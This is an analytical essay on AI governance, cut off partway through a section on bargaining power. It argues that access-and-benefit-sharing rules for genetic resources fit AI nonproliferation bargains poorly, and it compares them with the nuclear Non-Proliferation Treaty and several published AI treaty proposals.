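# Where the genetic-resources benefit-sharing analogy breaks down for AI bargains

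## How access and benefit-sharing works, and why it is raised for AI

Access and benefit-sharing (ABS) is a set of international and national rules on the use of genetic resources, which are plants, animals, microbes and viruses whose value lies in their genes or biochemistry. Under these rules, a company or researcher who wants to study such material (the user) first gets permission from the country or community that supplies it (the provider), and later gives back a share of what the work yields. The share may be money, training, research results or access to technology.

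ABS arose in response to a practice that critics call biopiracy. Botanists and firms from richer countries collected seeds, plants and soil samples without asking, turned some of them into crops, drugs and patents, and owed nothing to the places the material came from. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, made the fair sharing of benefits from genetic resources one of its three objectives, alongside conserving biodiversity and using it sustainably. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 August 2024* (2024) describes this objective as an attempt to correct historical injustices over who owns and controls genetic resources, traditional knowledge and biotechnology. Almost every state has joined the Convention, but the United States signed it and never ratified it.

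### The legal transaction

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources* recognises that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, and leaves each national government to decide, by its own law, who gets access to genetic resources. A user needs prior informed consent, which is permission the provider gives before access, knowing what the user intends. The user also needs mutually agreed terms, a contract with the provider that fixes the permitted use, the payments and any other benefits. The benefits shared under that contract include research results as well as commercial profits.

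A provider country may waive the consent requirement. Countries also promise to try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses, so the Convention does not aim to keep material out of use. Only countries of origin, or countries that acquired the material in accordance with the Convention, count as providers. A country therefore does not become a provider of specimens that its botanic garden shipped home in 1890.

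The Convention left most of the procedure open, and a supplementary treaty, the Nagoya Protocol, filled much of it in. According to the Government of Barbados' *What is the Nagoya Protocol and what is its objective?*, the Protocol was adopted on 29 October 2010 and entered into force on 12 October 2014. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* (2025), ties the duty to share to "utilization", which it defines as research and development on the genetic or biochemical composition of the material. Under this definition, a laboratory that studies coffee beans to find out how the plant makes caffeine is a user, while someone who imports the same beans to roast them owes nothing.

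Under the Protocol, a country that requires consent must explain how to apply, give a clear written decision within a reasonable time, issue a permit at the time of access and report the permit to an international register, the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House. Where indigenous or local communities have an established right to grant access, the country must also take measures under its domestic law to secure their approval. The contract must be in writing and may cover disputes, intellectual property, use by third parties and what happens if the user changes its plans.

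An annex to the Protocol lists benefits a user can offer. Ten kinds are monetary, including access fees, up-front payments, milestone payments, royalties and joint ownership of patents. Seventeen are non-monetary, including joint research, training, access to databases and the transfer of technology on favourable terms. The list is open-ended, and neither the Convention nor the Protocol sets a price.

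ABS therefore works on two layers. States promise one another to pass laws, and under those laws individual providers and users make deals. Payments come from these deals, not from the treaty itself, so when someone offers ABS as a precedent, it matters which layer they mean.

### One contract, from sample to royalty

Suppose a drug company wants two kilograms of bark from a tree that grows in Country P. The example and its prices are invented.

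The company applies to the authority that handles ABS in Country P. It names the species, the amount, the place of collection and the purpose, which is to screen the bark for painkillers. The tree grows on land where an indigenous community has a legal right to grant access, so the authority asks the community as well. Both agree, which gives the company prior informed consent.

The parties then negotiate the mutually agreed terms. The company will pay $20,000 when it collects the bark, $300,000 if a compound from the bark enters clinical trials, and 1% of net sales if a drug reaches the market. It will also hand over its screening results and train two of the country's chemists. It may not pass the bark to another firm without permission, and it must negotiate again if it decides to make a skin cream instead of a painkiller. Country P's law requires half of every payment to go to the community.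 The authority issues the permit and reports it to the Clearing-House, and the bark leaves the country.

Five years later a compound enters trials and the company pays the $300,000. In the eleventh year the drug goes on sale. It earns $50 million a year for ten years, so the royalty is $500,000 a year, or $5 million in total. Country P and the community together receive $20,000 + $300,000 + $5,000,000 = $5.32 million. Royalties make up 94% of this, and the first arrives more than a decade after the bark left the country.

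That is the lucky case, and most samples lead nowhere. If one sample in 20 yields a compound that reaches trials, and one in 200 yields a drug that reaches the market, the contract is worth far less on the day of signing:

$20,000 + $300,000/20 + $5,000,000/200 = $60,000

A third of that is the access fee, which Country P gets whatever happens. Discounting for the long wait would shrink the rest further. Actual receipts have also been small. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026) reviewed 103 national reports and count about $54 million over the reporting period for all countries with ABS laws combined.

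The contract ties each payment to a collection, a trial or a sale. Country P can observe the collection directly, but for sales it depends on the company's books and on the company admitting that the drug came from the bark. The royalty is a share of the value the company creates from the bark, so if the company creates no value, it owes no royalty and neither side has broken the contract.

### Pools instead of pairs

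A two-party contract fits badly when the same plant grows in several countries, when a virus is spreading and laboratories cannot wait for a contract to be negotiated, or when the user needs only the data. The Nagoya Protocol allows other arrangements. It obliges its parties to consider a global mechanism for cases that cross borders or in which consent cannot be obtained, and it does not apply where a specialised ABS agreement consistent with its aims does. A study for the Convention on Biological Diversity (2016) surveyed the existing multilateral mechanisms, two of which are proper ABS regimes.

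Under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, members put listed food and forage crops into a common pool. Breeders draw on the pool under one standard contract, and payments go to a shared fund instead of a country of origin.

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in 2011. Under it, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that use them commit vaccines, other supplies or money in return.

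Two other schemes are newer. The first covers digital sequence information (DSI), which is genetic sequence data that laboratories can use without the physical sample. In 2022, governments decided to set up a multilateral mechanism for sharing the benefits from DSI, as Health Policy Watch's *Biodiversity Deal Outlines an Open Access Digital Sequence Information Paradigm* reported. The mechanism's Cali Fund asks large companies that use DSI to contribute but does not require it.

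The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is meant to do for pathogens with pandemic potential what the PIP Framework does for flu. Its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (the PABS annex) is still unfinished.

Pooling loosens the link between individual providers and payments. This makes the schemes workable, but some supporters of ABS dislike it. Bot Populi's *Large Looting Models*, a civil-society commentary, calls the Cali Fund a backward step for accountability, because a company that once had to reach agreement with a specific community can now pay into a general fund, and the community loses its chance to refuse.

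### What an AI nonproliferation bargain is

An AI nonproliferation bargain is an agreement in which states receive benefits in return for not building specified AI capabilities that they could otherwise build. The obvious precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and, in exchange, may share in peaceful nuclear technology.

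The capability at issue is usually frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data. They call the computing power this takes compute, and often count it in operations (FLOP). Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. A developer who wants to keep control offers hosted access instead, keeping the model on its own computers while users send requests over the internet. The developer can then limit what users do or cut them off.

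In the simplest bargain, Country P would agree not to train any model with more than a fixed number of operations. In return, a frontier AI state, meaning a country whose companies build the most advanced systems, would give it hosted access to strong models and some money for digital infrastructure. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the frontier AI states at the start of 2025 were primarily the United States and China. Companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up.

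Published proposals differ a good deal from this sketch. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research while everyone keeps access to today's safe applications. The agreement would bind the strongest states as well as the others.

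### Who has raised benefit-sharing for AI, and what they meant

"Benefit-sharing" is now a common phrase in writing on AI governance, and its users mean at least three different things by it.

Many writers use "benefit sharing" to mean an inducement. Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit sharing broadly, as any effort to support and accelerate international access to AI's benefits. Its supporters may want economic development, technological self-determination or geopolitical advantage, and it can consist of sharing the inputs to AI (compute, data, talent), access to finished systems, or money. Only the geopolitical motive involves a trade. Dennis and colleagues argue that states may gain collectively from common safety rules, but that each has a reason to avoid them, especially if it fears for its own AI industry. Benefits that depend on taking part would change that incentive. Their analysis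 also comes close to describing a payment for forbearance. If a frontier AI state can credibly promise to share its gains, another state may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky race. They warn, however, that in some models of AI competition, sharing technology can narrow the gap and tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Others have made the inducement argument more briefly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that membership in an international AI collaborative, with access to its safe technology, could reward countries for joining a regime that restricts military AI or tightens regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes distributing AI resources as a way to win over states behind the frontier. Under the proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), treaty signatories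 would share in the gains from a single joint AI project. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* argues that many countries behind the frontier will probably make their participation conditional on a share of the benefits.

A second group uses "benefit-sharing" to mean distribution without an exchange. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists equitable sharing of AI's benefits, with particular attention to poorer countries, as one of four functions of global AI governance. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* uses the term for deliberate redistribution, as in the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies pledge in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who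 contributed nothing directly to making it.

The claim that countries are owed the benefits of AI is hard to reconcile with a bargain that offers those benefits in exchange for signing. If a country is owed them anyway, withholding them because it refused to sign looks like withholding a debt. ABS has the same tension. A poor country with no new virus to offer needs vaccines as much as a poor country that has just found one, but under a strict exchange it has nothing to trade for them.

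The third meaning is payment for an input, and this one involves ABS directly. Bot Populi points out that the Cali decision lists AI companies among the users of DSI that should pay, because developers train biological AI models on genetic sequences. It suggests that this may be the first UN decision to accept that AI companies owe something to the providers of training data, and that it may be a good precedent for creative works. This is the closest the literature comes to an argument from ABS to AI, but it concerns AI companies as ordinary users of an input that somebody else supplied. It doesn't apply to states that agree to build less, and Bot Populi is ambivalent even about the precedent.

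No one appears to have worked out a case for ABS as the model for an AI nonproliferation bargain. Writers who propose such bargains and cite precedents tend to draw them from arms control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) takes its examples of benefit-sharing from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which supports peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which supports peaceful uses of chemistry. The preamble of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, invokes earlier arms control and nonproliferation agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as models, and considers how governments can give others an incentive to take part.

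The case for ABS as a precedent therefore has to be reconstructed, and would probably run as follows. ABS is the branch of treaty law in which "benefit-sharing" has a settled legal meaning. It deals with a similar situation, in which firms in a few countries earn most of the money and many other countries want a share. It makes benefits conditional, and governments have actually operated it, as the 103 national reports of 2026 show, though they are not evidence that it has succeeded. The benefits listed in the Nagoya annex also match the forms of AI benefit-sharing surprisingly well. Joint research, training and technology transfer correspond to sharing AI inputs, admission to databases corresponds to sharing access, and royalties and trust-fund payments correspond to sharing proceeds.

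The benefits in genetic-resources agreements and AI bargains do match, but that leaves open whether what is given in exchange for them is similar. A precedent for a bargain has to fit on both sides, and five questions test whether this one does.

1. What does each side give? Country P handed over bark. A state in an AI bargain promises not to do something.
2. Who has bargaining power? That depends on each party's outside option, meaning what it can get if it refuses the deal. For a provider it starts with control of something the user wants.
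3. Which benefits can the supplier withhold from states that stay out? Economists call such benefits excludable, and an inducement that everyone receives anyway induces nobody.
4. What must the parties verify? A royalty follows from a sale that took place, while forbearance means that a training run did not.
5. How much must the benefits be worth, and to whom? A share of the proceeds is the natural measure when the provider's material went into the product. A state that forgoes a capability may reckon its price from what it gives up.

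## Comparing what each side gives

In the bark contract, Country P let a company take two kilograms of bark from land under its control, and so acquired a claim on whatever the company later earned from the bark. In an AI nonproliferation bargain, the same country would promise forbearance, meaning that it would continue not to do something it otherwise could, and would receive benefits for as long as it kept the promise. The benefits can look the same in both deals, even though they reward an action in the first and forbearance in the second.

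### Granting access and holding back

ABS depends on a causal link between the genetic resources and the benefits shared. According to *New benefit-sharing principles for digital sequence information* (2023), users must share the benefits "resulting from" their physical access to genetic resources and their use of them. In the bark contract, the royalty comes from sales of a drug that the bark made possible.

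An AI bargain has no such chain. If Country P promises not to train large models, the frontier AI state that pays for the promise gets a somewhat smaller chance that a dangerous system will appear there. It receives no data, chips or engineers from Country P, and nothing it sells contains anything from Country P. The lower risk may be worth a great deal, but it brings in no revenue.

An ABS contract works legally like a licence, since the company may not take the bark without one. An AI bargain is closer to a non-compete clause, under which a firm pays a departing engineer, who could otherwise work where she likes, to stay out of the industry for a year. States are similarly free to train models, since no general rule of international law obliges them to get a permit first. If the talks over AI fail, Country P can still build.

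The two bargains also differ in how much control the seller has over what it sells. Country P has sovereign rights over its trees, and the company can make its drug from them regardless of what neighbouring countries do. But every state is free to build AI, so Country P's promise not to build a system is worth little if Country Q trains the same one a year later. One state's restraint has its full value only if all the others hold back too, which is why Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must cover all countries.

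The money also comes from a different source in an AI bargain. The company paid the bark royalty out of income it would not have had without Country P. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that Country P had planned a national AI model that would cost $400 million and bring its economy $550 million. If it agrees to abandon the project, it gives up a net gain of $150 million, but the frontier AI state that sought the agreement gets no new income from which to pay compensation. That state must pay out of its own budget and justify the spending by the danger it avoids.

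Most countries have no such plan. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) counts only a handful of actors, concentrated in the United States, China and Europe, with the energy, compute, data, talent and capital to develop frontier models. A country outside that group gives up an option it might never have used and accepts whatever inspections and regulation come with the agreement. Losing the option is a real loss, but it appears in no accounts, and the two sides will disagree about its size.

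The two bargains also differ in timing. Country P cannot take the bark back once it has left the country, so the contract has to fix the later payments in advance. Forbearance has to continue every day, and a government can end it at any time. In an AI bargain, the party that hands over something it cannot take back may be the one supplying the benefits. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, warns that a recipient could abandon the agreement and keep the compute and model weights it had received.

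The state that holds back faces a risk that builds more slowly. If the supplier stops delivering, the obvious remedy is to start building again, but after ten years of not building, the country may have no engineers left who could do it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats benefit-sharing within an international agreement as an unsolved question. It also asks what recourse the others would have if one party controlled AI development and broke its word. A bark provider whose royalties stop can at least sue on the contract and refuse to give the company more samples.

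Biodiversity law does account for forbearance. A country that keeps a forest standing gives up timber and farmland, but the Convention on Biological Diversity deals with that cost outside its ABS rules. Under its financial provisions, developed countries undertake to help developing ones meet the extra costs of carrying out the treaty, and the money flows through the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites that Facility as a precedent for financing AI in developing countries. The Facility is also a better biodiversity precedent than royalties for paying states to bear a cost.

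### What the AI proposals ask and offer

The main proposals that link AI benefits to safety or nonproliferation differ in how much they ask a state to forgo. One of the milder ones, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), suggests an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms or AI projects, as complying with international oversight standards. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. If a carmaker in an uncertified country used locally built AI to design its brakes, it could lose its foreign customers even if the brakes were excellent.

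This scheme involves no payments. A government that regulates its AI industry keeps its export markets, and the industry may continue building as long as it meets the standards. The scheme therefore requires supervision, and requires developers to hold back only where the standards prohibit something.

O'Keefe asks for more and offers more. He proposes that the United States and its democratic allies build an agreement whose members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and act together to stop non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk ones. The states that gain most from frontier AI by default would have to contribute to the shared benefits. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would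 risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe says the benefits are meant to compensate states for the costs of regulation and nonproliferation, and to make the agreement look legitimate. Both purposes differ from a provider's claim to a share of what its material produced. He wants recipient states to say which benefits would attract them, because their needs vary and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

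Stauffacher's proposal has narrower restrictions. He models it on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest of banking to national law. For AI, binding rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply to models that combine very large training runs with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. For other models, countries would cooperate voluntarily in areas such as testing methods and incident reports, and would otherwise regulate as they pleased.

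In exchange, countries without frontier developers would get help adapting open models (models whose weights anyone can download), shared regional computing centres, and open models financed as public goods. Stauffacher thinks most nations will reject binding rules without such access, because the rules would look like an attempt by the leaders to stop others from catching up. He also argues that promising to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development does little to hold back any one country's. If he is right, most signatories would give up very little capability, and the access would mainly serve to win their consent.

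Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask for the most. Parties to their draft agreement would renounce artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, along with any activity that materially advances towards it. They would also accept limits on training and some research, and allow inspectors into their data centres. In return, they could keep owning AI chips and running existing models under supervision. Sales of AI chips would be approved by default between parties and denied by default to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

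Part of that offer is avoiding punishment. Scher and colleagues describe the freedom to make and possess chips without a protective response from other states as a positive incentive to join. A country that signs may keep doing something it already did, while a country that refuses may face export bans, sanctions or worse. This may well work, but calling it benefit-sharing stretches the term a long way.

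Two further proposals cover the benefits in more detail than the forbearance. Dennis and colleagues explain why their three forms of sharing (AI resources, access to systems, and money) are poor substitutes for one another. Resources such as compute help a country build its own AI but can spread dangerous capabilities. They consider access to systems relatively tractable if the supplier guards against misuse. Money gives the recipient the most flexibility but may not satisfy its wish to shape the technology.

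In a forbearance deal, a state that does not want to lose its technological independence will value compute more than cash, but compute is also the benefit most likely to help it break the agreement.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), written at Oxford, combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains under safe conditions. It comes closest to putting "benefit-sharing" and "nonproliferation" under one heading.

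The measures that followed from the Oxford work require little restraint from recipient governments. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes proposals for an AI summit in India in February 2026, including shared public models and datasets, a review of AI's local harms and benefits, and patent pools like those that widened access to medicines. The safety measures are mostly conditions on how developers license and release models. Nonproliferation of this kind limits what AI leaders share without requiring recipients to promise to stop building anything.

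| Proposal | What a state gives | What a state receives | What the benefit amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Oversight of AI that meets international standards | Trade with certified jurisdictions | Avoiding an import ban |
| O'Keefe | Safety regulation, and help in denying high-risk AI to non-members | Access to models, computing capacity, training, cash | Compensation for costs |
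| Dennis and colleagues | Compliance with safety protocols, where benefits serve as an incentive | AI resources, access to systems, or money | An inducement, in that case |
| Scher and colleagues | No work towards superintelligence, limits on training and research, inspections | Supervised ownership, purchase and use of AI chips | Permission to continue, and safety from enforcement |
| Adan and colleagues | Conditions of safety, including nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities | Economic gains, technology transfer, capacity-building | Mostly distribution |
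| Stauffacher | Binding rules on extreme risks from the most advanced systems | Help with open models, shared regional compute | The price of consent |

The last column is an interpretation, and some of the proposals' writers might dispute it. Still, no row contains anything like the bark. Where states give something, they give conduct. No benefit depends on how much a supplier earned from a particular country's contribution, so an ABS royalty clause would have nothing to apply to in any of these agreements.

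### The nuclear treaty as a closer match

O'Keefe, Stauffacher, and Scher and colleagues all look to the NPT, and its exchange does have the right form. Under Article III, states that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons also accept safeguards, the IAEA inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Article IV confirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it.

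If Country P joined this treaty, the arrangement would resemble an AI bargain. The treaty does not require Country P to supply uranium, though it may. Country P promises not to do something it could in principle do. Its benefit comes from the supplier's technology and does not vary with any profit the supplier makes from Country P's abstention. Inspectors check its compliance for as long as the promise lasts.

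AI bargains also resemble the NPT more than ABS in who is inspected. In ABS, the party that owes the benefits needs watching, because a company can hide its sales. In the NPT, inspectors visit the country that receives the benefits. Scher and colleagues compare their monitoring of AI chips to the safeguards that allow a country without nuclear weapons to have nuclear material. A state in such an agreement gives something both by abstaining and by opening its facilities to inspection.

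Under the NPT, a government that gives up nuclear weapons also benefits when its neighbours give them up, even if it never receives a reactor. A country that provides bark under ABS gets no comparable benefit from other countries' bark. If Country P fears an accident or an attack involving somebody else's AI, other states' promises of restraint partly compensate it for its own restraint, and money or model access only has to cover the remaining loss.

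Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's, which pairs the danger of nuclear war with the promise that peaceful applications should be available to all parties. They write that precedent shows states can put a mechanism into effect, but does not show that the mechanism will succeed. They say the NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, but note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea after leaving it.

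The benefit side has a worse reputation. Stauffacher reports that much of the Global South sees Article IV as under-delivered, and O'Keefe acknowledges similar disappointment with the IAEA's benefit programmes. The article's wording helps to explain why, because "fullest possible exchange" sets no quantity, deadline or budget, and a supplier can do very little without clearly breaking it. Stauffacher concludes that an AI equivalent needs access that is real, funded and early. ABS contracts are the better model on this point because they state amounts and the events that trigger them.

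The NPT and the AI proposals also differ over who must abstain. The treaty lets five states keep their weapons, subject to a duty under Article VI to pursue disarmament negotiations. O'Keefe's members could keep developing frontier AI if they regulated it. Stauffacher's binding rules would apply to American, Chinese, European and open models alike, and Scher and colleagues would stop the United States and China along with everyone else. In their draft, the countries with the most advanced AI industries would give up the most, which doesn't fit the ABS model of a rich user sharing benefits with a poor provider.

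### Objections to the nuclear comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case against the nuclear comparison of any of these sources. Its first objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most geopolitically important use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI is used in ordinary business software, medicine and logistics, so its most common uses are likely to be civilian, or at least not weapons.

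This objection has force, and O'Keefe concedes a version of it when he calls the match between AI chips and highly enriched uranium imperfect. A country can have nuclear electricity without the bomb, but it is much harder to give up a dangerous general model and keep all its useful capabilities. Scher and colleagues try to limit the loss by exempting specialised applications such as self-driving cars, and Stauffacher by restricting only the very top of the range. Whatever loss remains would make signing a much larger sacrifice than it was for most NPT members.

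The authors also argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and more efficient algorithms reduce the number needed. They compare the NPT system to an export cartel, which fails once buyers can go elsewhere. If they are right, the supplier in an AI bargain loses its threat to cut off supply and has less to offer in return for cooperation.

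Their remaining objection is that AI's strategic value increases by degrees, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. It makes sense to ask whether a state has a nuclear weapon, but any line in an AI treaty will be somewhat arbitrary and will need to move as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. The authors allow that superintelligence might give its first possessor a lasting advantage and so create a sharp divide, but they consider this unproven. Readers who find it plausible will think the nuclear comparison better than the article suggests, since superintelligence is what Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

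The authors recommend standards bodies instead, and point to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration. These institutions help people use a widely available technology safely, but do not pay anyone to abstain from it. If the authors are right that control will fail, the sensible response is to give up on a nonproliferation bargain or expect less of it. Their argument does not support ABS as an alternative, because a royalty on access is not a payment for forbearance, even if forbearance is hard to enforce.

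### When poorer states do supply something

A good reply is that many countries, unlike Country P, do more than agree to stay out of the way. AI companies depend on things that poorer states have, such as data about people and places, text and speech in local languages, genetic sequences, minerals, electricity and land for data centres. A country that supplies these is a contributor, so the ABS logic of giving contributors a share ought to apply to it.

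The reply is right about genetic data. Bot Populi describes Evo 2, a biological AI model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 100,000 species. The sequences came from physical samples, taken in places where somebody had looked after the plants, animals or patients. If a drug designer uses the model to produce a commercial protein, that product is still connected to the providers of the samples, though through software.

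Basecamp Research, a British firm that trains biological models on its own database, has tried to apply ABS to such data directly. It collects much of its material through agreements with communities, national parks and environmental agencies, and promises them a small part of the profit from any product. Bot Populi objects that most of the money pays local people for collecting samples, and that no outsider can trace which sequence led to which product inside a private model. It adds that investors already value the firm for the size of its database, while the communities receive none of that value. Bot Populi is criticising unfair terms in an ABS-type deal, and it assumes that such a deal is the right kind.

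Minerals are different because the buyer pays for a commodity at the sale and consumes it, as an importer does with coffee beans. If a mine in Country P sells copper that ends up in a data centre's wiring, Country P may deserve a higher price or higher taxes on the mine. But extending ABS to every physical input would turn it into a general claim on manufacturing profits.

Electricity and building sites lie somewhere in between. A host country grants access to something it controls and can attach conditions to the lease. Hosting also exposes the country to harm. Stauffacher describes attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, which interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. A host can reasonably ask for computing capacity or a share of revenue on top of rent, and it could use some clauses from the bark contract.

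The input claim cannot justify payment for forbearance. A country whose archives help to train a model has a claim on the developer whether or not it promises to build no models of its own, and a country that makes that promise may have supplied no data, copper or land. The same government may well hold both claims, but for different reasons.

The two claims can conflict. If Country P has a 1% royalty on products from models trained on its data, its income grows with the AI industry. An agreement that stops new large-scale training would probably reduce the sales that the royalty depends on. Country P would then be asking for a share of the industry's growth in one article and for payment to prevent that growth in another. A more moderate agreement would reduce the conflict, because the industry could keep growing below the limit.

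The Gulf states show how the claims can be hard to separate in practice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to keep developing secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes America's lead in compute. It also recommends spreading useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute. The Gulf governments would host data centres, which is an input, and would accept a ceiling on their relative position, which is close to forbearance. If they were compensated for both together, it would be unclear how much they were receiving for each.

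### Keeping the claims apart in a text

If a treaty merges payments for data with payments for forbearance, the country receiving them can lose money. Suppose AI companies owe Country P $4 million a year for data, and a frontier AI state agrees to pay it $10 million a year for not building a specified system. Country P should receive $14 million a year. But if the treaty promises only "$10 million a year in shared benefits", that state can count the companies' data payments towards the total and pay only $6 million for the forbearance, leaving Country P $4 million short each year.

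The claims also belong to different people. Payment for a community's plants or recordings should reach that community, as half of the bark money did. A government that promises not to build AI gives up a freedom of the state, so its treasury or public services are the natural recipients. If both payments went into a single fund controlled by the government, the community could lose the money it is owed.

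Confusing payment for data with benefits given for restraint is most serious when someone breaches an agreement. If Country P secretly trains a forbidden model, the other parties will want to suspend the benefits they gave in return for its restraint, but they should not be able to cancel payment for data that companies have already used. Likewise, if a company fails to pay a royalty, Country P should be entitled to collect the debt, but not to start a dangerous training run. Merging the two exchanges could make a commercial dispute over data grounds for leaving a security agreement.

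An agreement could prevent much of this with two short provisions. The first would base payments for data and other inputs on the use of those inputs, and continue the payments whether or not the provider joins or complies with the nonproliferation terms. The second would tie a separate list of benefits to forbearance and prevent input payments from counting towards them. This wording is illustrative and does not come from any of the proposals discussed here.

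Stauffacher wants negotiators to link risk obligations and access in one bargain. He has a good political reason, since poorer countries may not accept the obligations first and wait for access. Negotiators can still write the two promises as separate clauses within that bargain.

Clear labels matter because ABS vocabulary has already entered general writing about AI. *The Principle of Shared Utilization of Benefits*, for instance, applies a benefit-sharing principle to AI development and cites both the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Bonn Guidelines, a voluntary guide to ABS. A reader who sees "fair and equitable benefit-sharing" in a nonproliferation text may reasonably assume it refers to a contribution. If the money is compensation for restraint, drafters should call it that.

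### How far governments have gone

As of late 2026, no AI nonproliferation bargain appears to exist. Governments have discussed dangerous AI, restricted chip exports and offered one another technology, but no public agreement commits a state to forgo a specified AI capability in return for benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* observed in 2025 that many initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

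*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the major powers as "beginning to agree" about catastrophic AI risks while they compete over semiconductors and supply chains, though it calls the evidence scattered. India and many countries in the Global South have a different priority: who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions. The two groups could trade safety for access, but their differing priorities do not mean that they have begun to bargain.

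In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese government called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). Neither the channel nor the dialogue, as announced, requires either country to stop building anything. They could help prepare an agreement between the two states whose restraint would matter most, but that agreement would leave open what other countries should receive.

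The wider forum is the United Nations, whose members have set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Stauffacher proposes negotiating access and risk obligations together there, and he would have the UN's scientific panel review the threshold for binding rules. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the General Assembly established the panel in 2025 with a strictly scientific, non-political mandate. Setting the threshold is a political decision because it affects which countries' projects a treaty restricts, so the panel could more easily advise on the threshold than set it.

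Stauffacher cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. Many of the states that a bargain would need to compensate have therefore had little part in discussing its terms.

Governments have made faster progress on deals to build AI together. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and presents AI as an international megaproject that has brought together states diplomacy could not. Such partnerships show that access to AI can attract governments that otherwise have little to do with each other. They do not yet show what a government would accept for staying out of the AI race, because joining a megaproject gives it a reason to build more AI.

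## Working out who has bargaining power

The better a party's alternatives to a deal, the better the terms it can hold out for.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bark in Country P is worth $1 million to the drug company. The same tree grows in Country Q, and buying the bark there would leave the company $880,000 better off. Country P can then charge at most $120,000, because at any higher price the company will buy from Country Q. If a local tannery would pay Country P $20,000 for the bark, Country P will not accept less than that. The price will fall between $20,000 and $120,000, and economists often take the midpoint, $70,000, as a benchmark. If the tree grew only in Country P and the company had no other project to turn to, Country P could charge up to $1 million, even though the bark would be no more useful to the company.

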